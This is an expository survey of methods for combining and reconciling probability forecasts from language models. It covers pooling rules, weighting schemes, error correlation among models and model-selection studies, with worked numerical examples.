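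A model's incoherent answers tend to be its less accurate ones, which is a more useful result for someone with only one model. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven current models short records, such as a news source's past accuracy, and asked in separate calls for the probability of a claim, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim if the source was careful and if it was not. The last three answers imply a probability for the claim, which should match the direct one. The two differed by less than two percentage points on average for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and nearly all the models passed simpler checks such as negation. Within every model, larger mismatches went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62).

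Some error is unavoidable when a model gives two different answers to the same question, since both can't be right. The mismatch doesn't show which answer is wrong, and which one was less accurate varied by model. In the most incoherent cases, the implied probability was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the direct answer had the smaller average error for Claude Haiku 5.5.

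### A model trained to reconcile forecasts

Yuan and colleagues used the reasoning behind conflicting forecasts to decide how to reconcile them. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a cluster of related ones: the negation, alternatives that together covered every outcome, and broader or narrower versions. After a model discarded faulty questions, each cluster had about seven, including the original. GPT-5.1 then searched the web and forecast each question separately, giving a probability, a short explanation, reasons for and against, and the main uncertainties. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, was then given the whole cluster with its forecasts and reasoning. The probability it assigned to the token "yes" for each question became the revised forecast.

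The researchers trained this last model on ForecastBench questions, using a penalty with three roughly equal parts: the Brier score on the original questions, the constraint violations, and the squared distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts. The distance term discourages large changes to those forecasts without good reason. The researchers tested the system on 1,587 questions published after both GPT-5.1 and the small model were released, and excluded prediction-market sites from the searches.

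The Brier score fell from 0.1517 to 0.1375, a 9.3% improvement, and violations fell by 82% to 90% depending on the constraint. GPT-5.1's forecasts for an event and its negation added up to totals that differed from 100% by about 22 percentage points (root mean square) before the correction and about 7 afterwards. The researchers also tested simpler methods and versions of their own system with parts removed.

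| Method | Brier score | Violations of sums to 1 | Violations of narrower/broader order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 draws | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to reconcile the numbers, without the reasoning | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1 reading the clusters with the reasoning | −5.8% | −18% | −2% |
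| Trained without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained without the penalty for violations | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained on ten draws for one question, with no related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

(Negative numbers are improvements.) Another simple correction, a fixed formula that moves every forecast away from 50%, made the Brier score 1.7% worse.

The accuracy gain evidently came mainly from the reasoning. When the model was trained on the numbers alone, it improved the Brier score no more than the simple arithmetic of projection did. GPT-5.1 improved the score by 5.8% with reasoning, even without training.

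The related questions and the penalty for violations made the forecasts more coherent but had no detectable effect on accuracy. The version that read ten draws on the same question was almost as accurate as the full system, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.78). The full system's lead over a plain ten-draw average is also uncertain (p = 0.21). Generating related questions is therefore useful when a whole set of forecasts must agree, since averaging leaves many of the contradictions in place, but there is little reason to do it for a single accurate forecast.

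Averaging removes only contradictions that come from random variation between draws. Averaging ten draws cut the squared error by 76% for negations, but by only 21% for sets of three or more outcomes. Error from random variation alone would fall by 90%, so random variation accounts for about 85% of the negation error and about a quarter of the error for larger sets. The rest would remain however many draws the system averaged. Andrews and Sarkar found that 95% of gpt-oss-120b's answers were identical in all five runs, so averaging had almost no variation to remove and helped little.

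### Coherence without accuracy

A forecaster can be perfectly coherent but badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. No bettor can guarantee a profit against this person, but anyone who bets against the prediction will almost certainly make one. In a more realistic case, GPT-5.1 reconciled the numbers without the reasoning, and its forecasts satisfied every constraint but were less accurate than before.

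Finding a large contradiction is therefore stronger evidence than finding none, because it proves that at least one forecast is wrong, while consistent forecasts may still be wrong. Checks are most valuable for questions whose answers are years away, and Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from questions that resolve by 2028. Training a model only to pass such checks would be risky, because it could learn to give consistent forecasts that contain no information about the events. Including the Brier score in the training penalty, as Yuan and colleagues did, guards against this but requires questions with known outcomes.

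## Rules for combining forecasts into one

Most forecasting systems end up with several probabilities for the same question, from repeated draws, different models or different people, and need a rule that turns them into one number. Four simple rules cover most of what people use:

- The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities. With equal weights it is the ordinary mean.
- The median is the middle forecast, or the mean of the two middle ones.
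- The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the rest.
- The log-odds pool is a weighted average of the log odds, turned back into a probability. Statisticians also call it the logarithmic or geometric pool.

Suppose three forecasters give an event 60%, 90% and 99%. The mean is 83% and the median is 90%. A trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest forecasts is also 90%, because only the middle one remains. The log odds are 0.41, 2.20 and 4.60, which average 2.40, so the log-odds pool is about 92%.

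The log-odds pool equals the geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled so that yes and no add up to 1. The geometric mean is (0.60 × 0.90 × 0.99)^(1/3) = 0.812 for yes and (0.40 × 0.10 × 0.01)^(1/3) = 0.074 for no. These add up to 0.885, so the rescaled chance of yes is 0.812/0.885, again 92%. The results agree because the ratio of the two geometric means is the geometric mean of the odds, whose logarithm is the average of the log odds.

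A single forecast near 0% or 100% can dominate the log-odds pool:

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 90%, 99% | 83% | 90% | 92% |
| 60%, 90%, 99.99% | 83% | 90% | 98% |
| 0.1%, 90%, 99% | 63% | 90% | 49% |
| 60%, 90%, 100% | 83% | 90% | 100% |

A forecast of exactly 100% overrides all the others, and if another forecaster gives 0%, the pooled forecast is undefined. Because models tend to give round numbers, developers may need to limit every forecast to a range such as 1% to 99% before pooling.

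### What pooling guarantees

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, showed that the linear pool corresponds to the Brier score and the log-odds pool to the log score, both of which are proper scoring rules. Each pool gives the forecast with the largest guaranteed improvement in its corresponding score over picking one of the forecasters at random.

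In the example, if the event happens, the mean forecast has a Brier score of 0.029, while the three forecasters' scores average 0.057. If it doesn't happen, the mean forecast scores 0.689 and the forecasters' scores average 0.717. The mean forecast is better by 0.028 either way, which is the variance of the three forecasts. Any other forecast would have a smaller advantage under one of the two outcomes. Similarly, the log-odds pool's log score is better than the forecasters' average by 0.12 under either outcome.

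The guarantee is only relative to the average forecaster. If the event happens, the forecaster who said 99% scores 0.0001 and beats every pool. The guarantee also doesn't mean that more disagreement makes a group more accurate, as earlier critics cited by Douven point out. The pool's advantage over the average forecaster grows with the spread of the forecasts, but the average forecaster's error can grow even more.

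### The commitments of each rule

*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the theory of pooling, much of which concerns two consistency requirements. One is that splitting an outcome into parts should not change its pooled probability. Suppose two forecasters both give a central bank a 50% chance of cutting its rate, but the first thinks it will probably hold otherwise and the second thinks it will probably raise. The pooled probability of no cut should be the same whether "no cut" is treated as one outcome or split into "hold" and "raise".

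| | Cut | Hold | Raise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Second forecaster | 50% | 5% | 45% |
| Linear pool | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Log-odds pool | 62.5% | 18.75% | 18.75% |

The linear pool puts the probability of a cut at 50% whether the question has two possible answers or three. The logarithmic pool puts it at 50% with two answers but 62.5% with three, because each of the other two outcomes has one forecaster who nearly rules it out. Anyone using the logarithmic pool therefore has to decide whether to pool before or after splitting a question into parts.

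The linear pool meets this requirement only if each forecaster's weight is the same for every outcome. Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that weights that vary by event can produce inconsistent probabilities. If we trusted the first forecaster fully on holds and the second fully on raises, the probabilities here would add up to 140%.

The second requirement is that the order of pooling and updating on shared news should not matter. If two forecasters are at 20% and 80%, their log-odds pool is 50%. A report that is nine times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no raises the pool to 90%. If the forecasters update on the report first, they move to 69% and 97%, and their pool is again 90%. The news adds the same amount to everyone's log odds, so it adds that amount to the average too, provided the weights add up to 1.

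With the linear pool, pooling before updating gives 90%, and updating before pooling gives 83%. The results differ because the weights stay fixed. The forecaster at 80% had considered the report much more likely, so its arrival is evidence for giving that forecaster more weight. If the weights shifted accordingly, to 74% for that forecaster and 26% for the other, updating first would also give 90%.

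No useful rule meets both requirements. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) cites a 1984 theorem by Christian Genest that any rule that meets both, and returns the shared forecast when everyone agrees, must copy one forecaster. The theorem applies to questions with more than two outcomes, or to sets of related questions. A single yes-or-no question has nothing to split, so the two requirements don't conflict for the log-odds pool.

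Pooling also cannot guarantee a third desirable property. If every forecaster thinks two events are unrelated, the pooled forecast should arguably treat them as unrelated too. In Pennock and Wellman's example, one such forecaster gives the two events probabilities of 50% and 50%, and another gives them 80% and 60%. The linear pool gives the events 65% and 55%. If they were unrelated, the chance of both happening would be 35.75%, but the linear pool puts it at 36.5%. The logarithmic pool preserves independence for two events but can fail to do so for three.

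Failing to meet these requirements may not matter much. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports an objection by Dennis Lindley and by Genest and Zidek that a pooled forecast is nobody's belief and need not behave like one person's. Meeting the requirements can even be undesirable. In *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), a man asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor thinks Nixon probably is one, the man should ignore that professor's view on where Nixon lives. A linear pool with fixed weights can't do this because it uses only the forecasts about residence.

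### Matching the rule to the situation

Consistency requirements don't show which rule is most accurate. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, looked for the situations in which each rule gives exactly the right probability, then simulated how much worse the forecasts are under the wrong rule. Three of these situations are relevant to forecasting.

A question about Cambridge may mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If one source gives the probability under one reading, a second source gives it under the other, and the two readings are equally likely, then the mean of the two probabilities is exactly right.

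When two models start from even odds and see independent evidence, such as a picture for one and a text for the other, the right method is to multiply their odds. Two forecasts of 80% have odds of 4 to 1 each, so together they give 16 to 1, or about 94%. Averaging the probabilities or the log odds would give 80%.

The third situation is like the second, except that each model reports double the log odds that its evidence supports. Averaging the two doubled figures gives the same result as adding the two correct ones, so the log-odds pool is exactly right.

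| Situation | Mean | Log-odds pool | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readings of the question | 0 | 0.1% | 5.7% |
| Independent evidence | 6.0% | 4.7% | 0 |
| Independent evidence, exaggerated | 1.0% | 0 | 7.9% |

The figures show how much less probability each rule gave to what happened than the best rule did, as a geometric average calculated from the log scores of Tammet and colleagues. The log-odds pool was the safest of the three rules here, though a different choice of situations could change that. For any two forecasts, all three rules give a combined forecast on the same side of 50%, so counting how often each rule is on the right side can't distinguish them.

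Dietrich and List recommend geometric pooling when all forecasters have the same information and multiplication when each forecaster's information is private. Real forecasters rarely fit either case exactly. Several models reading the same search results are closer to the first, though how much independent evidence they hold has to be measured separately. If they do hold some, the pooled forecast should be more extreme than an average.

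### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Equal weights have a strong record with human forecasters, even though giving better forecasters more weight seems obviously right. Clemen (1989) reviewed the research in *Combining forecasts* and concluded that simple combinations often work reasonably well compared with complex ones. The main reason is that unequal weights have to be estimated from a limited record.

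Suppose two unbiased forecasters have Brier scores of 0.15 and 0.18, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The plain mean of their forecasts scores 0.148. The best weights, 72% and 28%, would score 0.145, which is only about 2% better. Estimating the weights from past questions adds error that raises the expected score by a fraction of roughly (k − 1)/n for k forecasters and n shared questions. With these two forecasters, estimated weights start to beat equal ones only after about 45 questions. With ten forecasters and 50 questions, the estimation error would make the score about 18% worse, which is more than the improvement good weights usually bring.

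Human forecasters' track records are often short and incomplete. People skip questions, join late and drop out, so two forecasters' scores may come from different questions. A good record can also be due to luck. Weighting forecasters by past accuracy makes sense when the differences in skill are large and lasting and the forecasters have answered many of the same questions. The Good Judgment Project was better able than most to weight people by their records.

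A cruder method is to drop the weakest forecasters and weight the others equally. It needs much less data because it requires only a rough ranking. In summer 2026, for example, Metaculus's team of ten selected bots did far better than the team of all 274.

### Crowds of models

The first well-known test of combining forecasts from models gave every model equal weight. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of 12 models on 31 questions from a three-month tournament and compared it with the forecasts of 925 people. The combined models did better than always answering 50% and did not differ significantly from the human crowd, though a test with 31 questions could have missed a fairly large difference. The study is now mostly of historical interest, as an early sign that combining models could make up for their individual weaknesses.

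Douven tested whether learned weights do better. Without search, 15 models gave probabilities for statements from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Douven fitted two combining methods to 160 earlier questions: a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the models' probabilities into a probability, and a small neural network. Douven then tested both methods on 94 questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff.

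| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| Small neural network | 0.264 |
| Mean | 0.313 |
| Median | 0.343 |

The log-odds pool did worse than the median. Both learned methods beat every individual model and every simple rule, and Douven concludes that they exploit differences in the models' errors. But the models were overconfident about questions on which they had almost no information, and the table suggests that most of the gain came simply from moving their forecasts closer to 50%. Logistic regression improved on the mean's score by 0.072, and always answering 50% would have improved on it by 0.063.

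The learned methods were somewhat better at telling true statements from false ones. The mean of the models ranked a random true statement above a random false one 49.8% of the time, which is about chance. Logistic regression did so 63% of the time and the network 66%. However, logistic regression beat the mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from large gains on a minority of them.

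Douven also found a formula that uses only two models. It subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and applies the logistic function to the difference. It scored 0.243, almost as good as the regression with all fifteen models. The formula can only produce forecasts between 27% and 73%, so none of them can be very confident. Its score is even less impressive because Douven derived the formula from data that included about half of the test questions.

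The regression's weights are hard to interpret. Nine of the fifteen were negative, so a higher forecast from those models lowered the combined one. Douven found that models with more independent errors tended to have weights further from zero (a rank correlation of 0.48), while accuracy was unrelated to weight. With fifteen models, that correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Regressions on many similar inputs also tend to produce unstable weights with opposite signs. Some models may already have learned the answers to the questions used to fit the weights.

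### Two weaker models against a stronger one

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, used a much larger record, made up of forecasts by 70 models on ForecastBench. They formed 16 overlapping groups of models, each with more than 1,000 questions that all its members had answered. Many of these were parts of combined questions, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities. In each group, they tested whether any two weaker models could together match or beat the strongest one. They fitted the weights on half of the group's questions and tested them on the other half. The groups contained 1,121 pairs of weaker models.

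| Rule | Groups with a winning pair | Winning pairs | Pairs at least as good as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pool | 11 of 16 | 28% | 96% |
| Learned log-odds pool | 8 of 16 | 7% | 91% |
| Mean | 8 of 16 | 6% | 66% |
| Equal-weight log-odds pool | 8 of 16 | 5% | 61% |

With the learned linear pool, at least one pair of models matched or beat the strongest single model in 11 of 16 groups. This is the headline finding, but it overstates what a developer could expect. Peng and colleagues used the test scores themselves to find the best pair in each group, from about 70 on average, and a pair chosen this way usually owes part of its score to luck. They also chose the strongest single model by its test score, which favors the single model, but from at most 18 models per group. A fairer test would pick the pair on the first half of the questions and score it on the second. A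 developer who picked a pair at random would have had a 28% chance of matching or beating the strongest model.

Luck doesn't explain all of the wins, though. When Peng and colleagues required at least 4,000 shared questions, 65 of 97 pairs won. In one group of mostly older models, 27 of 28 pairs won.

The fitted weights suggest that much of this success came from scaling forecasts down. Peng and colleagues let the weights add up to any amount, so their linear pool can lower or raise all the forecasts as well as average them. In the five groups where pairs did best, the best pair's weights add up to between 0.66 and 0.79. In one of these groups, a pool of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, with weights of 0.59 and 0.07, scored 0.141, against 0.168 for Claude 3 Opus, the strongest single model. If both models in the pool forecast 60%, the pool would give 40%. This pool is mostly a scaled-down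 version of one model's forecast, which would help against a bias toward yes. In seven groups of mostly newer models, the best pair's weights add up to about 1, so those forecasts apparently needed less correction.

Peng and colleagues checked whether correcting single models could explain the gains. They recalibrated each weaker model by adjusting its log odds to fit past outcomes. The best of these recalibrated models matched or beat the strongest model in 7 of 16 groups, but matched the best pair in only 2. Combining therefore seems to provide gains that correction alone does not. But they did not recalibrate the strongest model, so it is unclear how often a pair would beat a recalibrated version of it.

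Adding more models did not reliably help. The learned linear pool had a winning combination of two models in 11 of the 16 groups, of three models in 12, and of four or five in 11. Larger combinations also offer more chances for one to win by luck, which makes the lack of improvement more telling. Pairs of weaker models usually aren't a way to save money either. Only 2 of the 16 groups had a winning pair whose combined input price was lower than the strongest model's.

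### Why learned weights may suit models better

Weights are easier to estimate for models than for people, because a developer can keep the same panel for months, require an answer to every question, and quickly collect forecasts on hundreds of shared questions. By the rough formula above, estimating the weights worsens the score by about 0.2% for two models and 500 questions, and by about 9% for Douven's fifteen models and 160 questions. The true losses are higher when questions have related outcomes, because such questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Peng and colleagues split the parts of combined questions at random, so closely related parts could end up in both halves and make the learned weights look better than they would on new questions.

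A developer can also keep adjusting the weights as questions resolve. Neyman and Roughgarden proved that, with a bounded score such as the Brier score, a simple updating procedure scores almost as well in the long run as the best fixed weights. Its total shortfall grows at most with the square root of the number of questions, so the upper bound on the average shortfall per question halves each time the number of questions quadruples.

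Developers may replace a model before its record is long enough to learn good weights from. They release new versions every few months, and a new version, or the same version with a new prompt or search tool, can make different mistakes. A developer can test a new model on old questions, but only on those that resolved after its training cutoff, so its record starts short. Until the record is longer, equal weights with a correction for overconfidence are a sensible default. Neither Douven nor Peng and colleagues compared their learned weights with a recalibrated mean, so it is still unknown how much the weights themselves contribute.

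## How much independent information several models hold

Averaging forecasts helps only if the forecasters make different mistakes. Two formulas show how much it helps. The first compares the average with the individual forecasts, and the second predicts what additional forecasters would contribute.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The mean forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. The difference of 0.01 equals the variance of the two forecasts, since each is 0.1 from their mean.

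The same relation holds for any number of forecasts. A member's error equals the error of the average plus the member's distance from the average. Squaring this sum and averaging over the members gives

members' mean squared error = squared error of the average + variance of the forecasts.

The cross term disappears because the forecasts' differences from their average add up to zero. Aitchison and colleagues credit this identity, the ambiguity decomposition, to a 1994 paper by Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby. The reduction in error from averaging is the same whatever the outcome, as in the earlier example of three pooled forecasts, so a developer can calculate it before the question resolves. For two forecasts, it is a quarter of their squared difference.

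The second formula uses the error correlation r, which measures how far two forecasters miss on the same questions in the same direction. Suppose n forecasters have errors that average zero, with the same variance v and the same correlation r between every pair. The variance of their average error is then

v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

If the errors of n forecasters each have variance v and every pair of errors has correlation r, the error of their average forecast has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. With independent errors, that variance would be v/n, so averaging n correlated forecasts is as accurate as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. The survey statistician Leslie Kish published this result in 1965.

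| Error correlation | Worth of 3 forecasters | Worth of 10 | Worth of unlimited numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The formula leaves out bias, which averaging can't remove if all the forecasters share it.

### Repeated draws, different prompts, different models

A developer can get several forecasts by running one model repeatedly, by varying the prompt, or by using different models. Repeated runs take the least effort but can remove the least error, because averaging them reduces only the random variation between runs, not the model's average error on the question. Averaging three independent runs removes two-thirds of the random variance, and averaging five removes 80%.

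Psychologists have also studied averaging one person's repeated guesses, which they call the "crowd within." Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found in 2008 that this helps less than averaging guesses from different people. In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig found that it helped more when people reconsidered from a different premise before guessing again.

*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), an earlier version of the paper on belief forms, shows how quickly the benefit of extra draws shrinks. On 400 ForecastBench questions, with market prices hidden, the Brier Index was 66.6 for one draw of Gemini 3.1 Pro, 67.5 for the mean of three and 67.6 for the mean of five. These correspond to Brier scores of roughly 0.112, 0.106 and 0.105. The drop from one draw to three implies that random variation adds about 0.009 to the score of a single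 draw, so averaging unlimited draws would lower the score only to about 0.103. On 113 Metaculus questions, the Brier score fell from 0.160 for one draw to 0.148 for the mean of three, which implies a limit of about 0.142.

Draws vary more when each one runs its own searches. One of the Metaculus questions asked whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Five draws had a mean of 57% and a standard deviation of 20 points. One draw gave a final forecast of 28%, citing the site's use of fixed map images, which take years to update. The site did not make the change. By the first formula, averaging improved the score by 0.03 to 0.04 compared with picking a draw at random, but the average still scored much worse than the one draw that included this decisive fact.

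Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, compared all three sources of variation. Fifteen open-weight models gave 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee a conference's attendees drank. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten. The errors of two draws from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes thirty draws worth 1.10 independent ones. For draws from two different models, the correlation was 0.591, so thirty draws, each from a different model, would be worth 1.65 independent ones.

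| Change | Reduction in the combined answer's error |
|---|---|
| Thirty draws of one model instead of one | 1.7% (median of 15 models) |
| Ten draws at temperature 1.0 instead of 0.4 | 0.3%, not significant |
| A different problem-solving template for each of five models | 4.6%, not significant after correction |
| Five similarly accurate models instead of five draws of one | 6.6% |

(Errors here are absolute, and the researchers capped them at five powers of ten.) Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose its words more randomly, more than quadrupled the spread of the answers but hardly changed the error of their average, because the extra spread was noise that averaging removed.

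Once the researchers subtracted a model's average error on a problem, the errors that remained in different draws were unrelated. Averaging gained so little because most of the error was the same in every draw. The one exception was a separate set of 15 questions about how many objects a container held, where the average of thirty draws from gpt-oss-20b had 22% less error than a single draw. All these models were small, ran without extended reasoning and had no search tool, so draws from a current forecasting system may well differ more.

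### Shared luck in the error correlation

Spiro also calculated error correlations for the 568 Metaculus questions that showed the bias toward yes. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini, for a mean of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise" and that consulting all three is only slightly more informative than consulting one.

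This overstates how much the models share, because Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and outcomes are partly luck. If an event has a true probability of 50%, a perfect forecaster has an error of +0.5 or −0.5, and every other perfect forecaster has the same error.

Suppose two forecasters each report the true probability of 50% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance of each one's error is 0.26, of which 0.25 comes from the outcome and 0.01 from the noise. Only the outcome part is common to both, so their errors have a correlation of 0.25/0.26 = 0.96, although their own mistakes are unrelated. By the second formula, ten such forecasters are worth 1.04 independent ones. This is correct for the Brier score, which would fall only from 0.260 to 0.251 if the ten were averaged. But averaging would remove 90% of the variance due to noise,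 which is the only part of the error that forecasters can reduce.

The raw correlation also rises as forecasters improve. With noise of 0.3 instead of 0.1, it would fall to 0.74. Higher correlations among better models therefore don't prove that the models have become more alike.

Spiro's data can be roughly corrected for luck. The Metaculus community's Brier score on the same questions was 0.084. If that score was entirely due to luck, subtracting it from the variance of each model's errors and from each pair's covariance lowers the mean correlation from 0.77 to about 0.5, and ten models would be worth 1.8 independent ones instead of 1.3. The community presumably made some avoidable mistakes, so the true correlation is probably between 0.5 and 0.77. Without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, the same correction gives about 0.6.

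Spiro's figures also show that combining the models would have helped. Given their scores, biases and correlations, the plain average of the three forecasts should have a Brier score of about 0.150. The models scored 0.175 on average, and the best of them, Claude, scored 0.161. Averaging the three should therefore lower the score by about 0.026 compared with picking one at random. In Murphy's two tests, averaging three draws from one model lowered the score by about 0.006 and 0.012, though those tests used different models and mostly different questions.

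The comparison with people is weaker still. Spiro cites 2014 work by Albert Mannes and colleagues that puts the typical correlation between people's errors at 0.1 to 0.3, and calls the models' correlation three to five times higher. On Spiro's questions, luck alone would have pushed people's correlations above that range. If luck contributes 0.084, two people with unrelated mistakes could have a correlation of 0.3 only if the variance of their errors was 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The human figures therefore probably come from a different kind of task or measure. A fair comparison would calculate the same correlation for individual Metaculus forecasters on the same 568 questions.

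### Better measures

The squared difference between two forecasts avoids the problem because the outcome cancels out. It shows directly how much averaging reduces error, but not whether two models agree because they are both right or because they share a mistake. Aitchison and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a similar but logarithmic measure of how far two forecasts are from their midpoint.

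To find shared mistakes, a researcher can subtract a strong reference forecast, instead of the outcome, from each model's forecast. A market price from the same date would work if the models hadn't seen it. This removes most of the luck in how the questions resolved, but any mistake in the reference appears in every model's error and raises the correlation between those errors again. The most direct test for a developer is to add a model to the combination and see how much the score improves on new questions.

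Researchers can compare two models' errors by taking the multiple-choice questions both got wrong and counting how often they chose the same wrong answer. Excluding correct answers keeps two accurate models from looking alike just because both usually answer correctly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%.

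Models may make the same mistakes partly because of the questions themselves. Some wrong answers are usually more tempting than others, and a wrong answer designed to mislead would attract unrelated forecasters too, including people. Accurate models also fail mainly on the hardest questions, some of which may have a faulty answer key. This could explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different companies.

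### Why models err alike

Spiro suggests three causes for these correlations: overlapping training text, similar training after the text-prediction stage, and similar architectures. Shared search results can't explain them because the models had no search tool. But the lack of news could partly explain them, since three models with no information about an event will all fail to account for its consequences.

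Shared training text is the most obvious cause, but the evidence for it is indirect. Spiro compared the average errors of models and human forecasters in each of five subject areas. For questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.87, which is consistent with models inheriting human biases from their training text. But five areas is a very small sample, and for later questions the correlation was −0.28.

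In the Fermi study, all fifteen models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. This shared tendency explained a median of only 17% of the variation in a model's average error across problems, and correlations between the models were still 0.60 to 0.69 after Fortuna and Bertalanič removed it. Wrong answer keys were not the main reason either, since removing the 5.5% of problems with a suspect key changed the models' shared error by about 5%. The remaining correlation could come from knowledge the models learned from similar text or from features of the problems that mislead anyone.

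Kim and colleagues found more direct evidence that models with a common origin tend to make the same errors. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate of agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. Models with different names may also be the same model. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them. In the Fermi study, by contrast, models from the same family were not detectably more correlated than others.

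Later training can make models more alike or more different. Training on people's preferences may give chatbots similar habits of caution or confidence. In the tests by Aitchison and colleagues, a version of gpt-oss-120b trained on forecasting questions differed more from Gemini 3 Pro than GPT-5 did. The tests didn't include gpt-oss-120b as it was before this training, so the difference may already have existed.

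Shared search results are the easiest cause of similar forecasts for developers to change. Aitchison and colleagues gave every model the same research on each question, which probably made the forecasts more alike, while the draws in the WorldAtlas example diverged because each came from a separate search. None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes. An experiment could compare how far apart several models' forecasts are when they all read the same articles and when each model searches on its own. The result would also help developers decide how far to extremize a combined forecast, since evidence that every model has read should count only once.

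### Choosing models that differ

Aitchison and colleagues tested how best to divide five draws per question among five models, with at most three draws from each. They scored all 101 possible combinations on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used two draws from the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and none from Kimi K2.5.

They then removed one model at a time and looked for the best combination of the remaining ones. Without Grok 4, the score fell by 1.7 points on Metaculus's baseline scale, which corresponds to giving about 1.2% less probability to what happened. Removing the fine-tuned model lowered the score by 0.6 points, and removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was only the third-best forecaster on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others'. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro made little difference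 because each could stand in for the other, so removing both might have lowered the score much more.

The ranking is plausible but uncertain. The researchers used the same 113 questions to pick the best combinations and to score them, and they gave no confidence intervals. A difference of 1.7 points is small for a sample of this size. The researchers consider the order of the models more reliable than the exact figures.

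A less accurate model can still improve a combined forecast if its errors differ enough from the better model's. For two unbiased models with Brier scores of 0.15 and 0.18, like the earlier pair, the plain average beats the better model only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.82. With the best possible weights, the weaker model gets a positive weight only if the correlation is below 0.91. Above that, the best combination subtracts part of the weaker model's forecast, because this cancels some of the error the two models share. Douven's formula that subtracted Claude Haiku's forecast from Gemini Pro's may have worked partly for this reason. The raw correlation, including luck, is the right one for these calculations because the aim is to predict the total Brier score.

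Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, studied the same choice for models that answer only true or false. They proved that if the models' errors are independent, picking the most accurate ones is always best. With correlated errors, even an unlimited number of models leaves an error rate of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√r),

where a is the accuracy of each model, r is the correlation between the hidden variables that determine their errors, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each model is right 80% of the time, the combined answer is still wrong 12% of the time with r = 0.5 and 17% of the time with r = 0.8.

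Turkmen and colleagues recommend building the group one model at a time, adding whichever model provides the most new information about the answer given those already chosen. On medical questions, general exam questions and movie reviews, this beat choosing the most accurate models. In one example, a group with an average accuracy of 81% got a medical question wrong because its GPT models shared a mistake, while a more varied group with an average accuracy of 72% got it right. They didn't test the method on forecasts, where a developer would have to estimate the shared information from far fewer resolved questions.

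Differences between models matter most when the models are about equally accurate, as they were in Aitchison and colleagues' test. Accuracy varied much more in the Fermi study, where researchers tried 4,928 mixtures of two to five models. None did significantly better than repeated draws from the single most accurate model. Among the five-model mixtures, the error of the combined answer correlated at 0.98 with the members' average error and hardly at all with how similar their mistakes were. Murphy likewise found that adding weaker models that used the same prompts and search results lowered the score on ForecastBench.

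## Extremizing: when a combined forecast should be bolder than its parts

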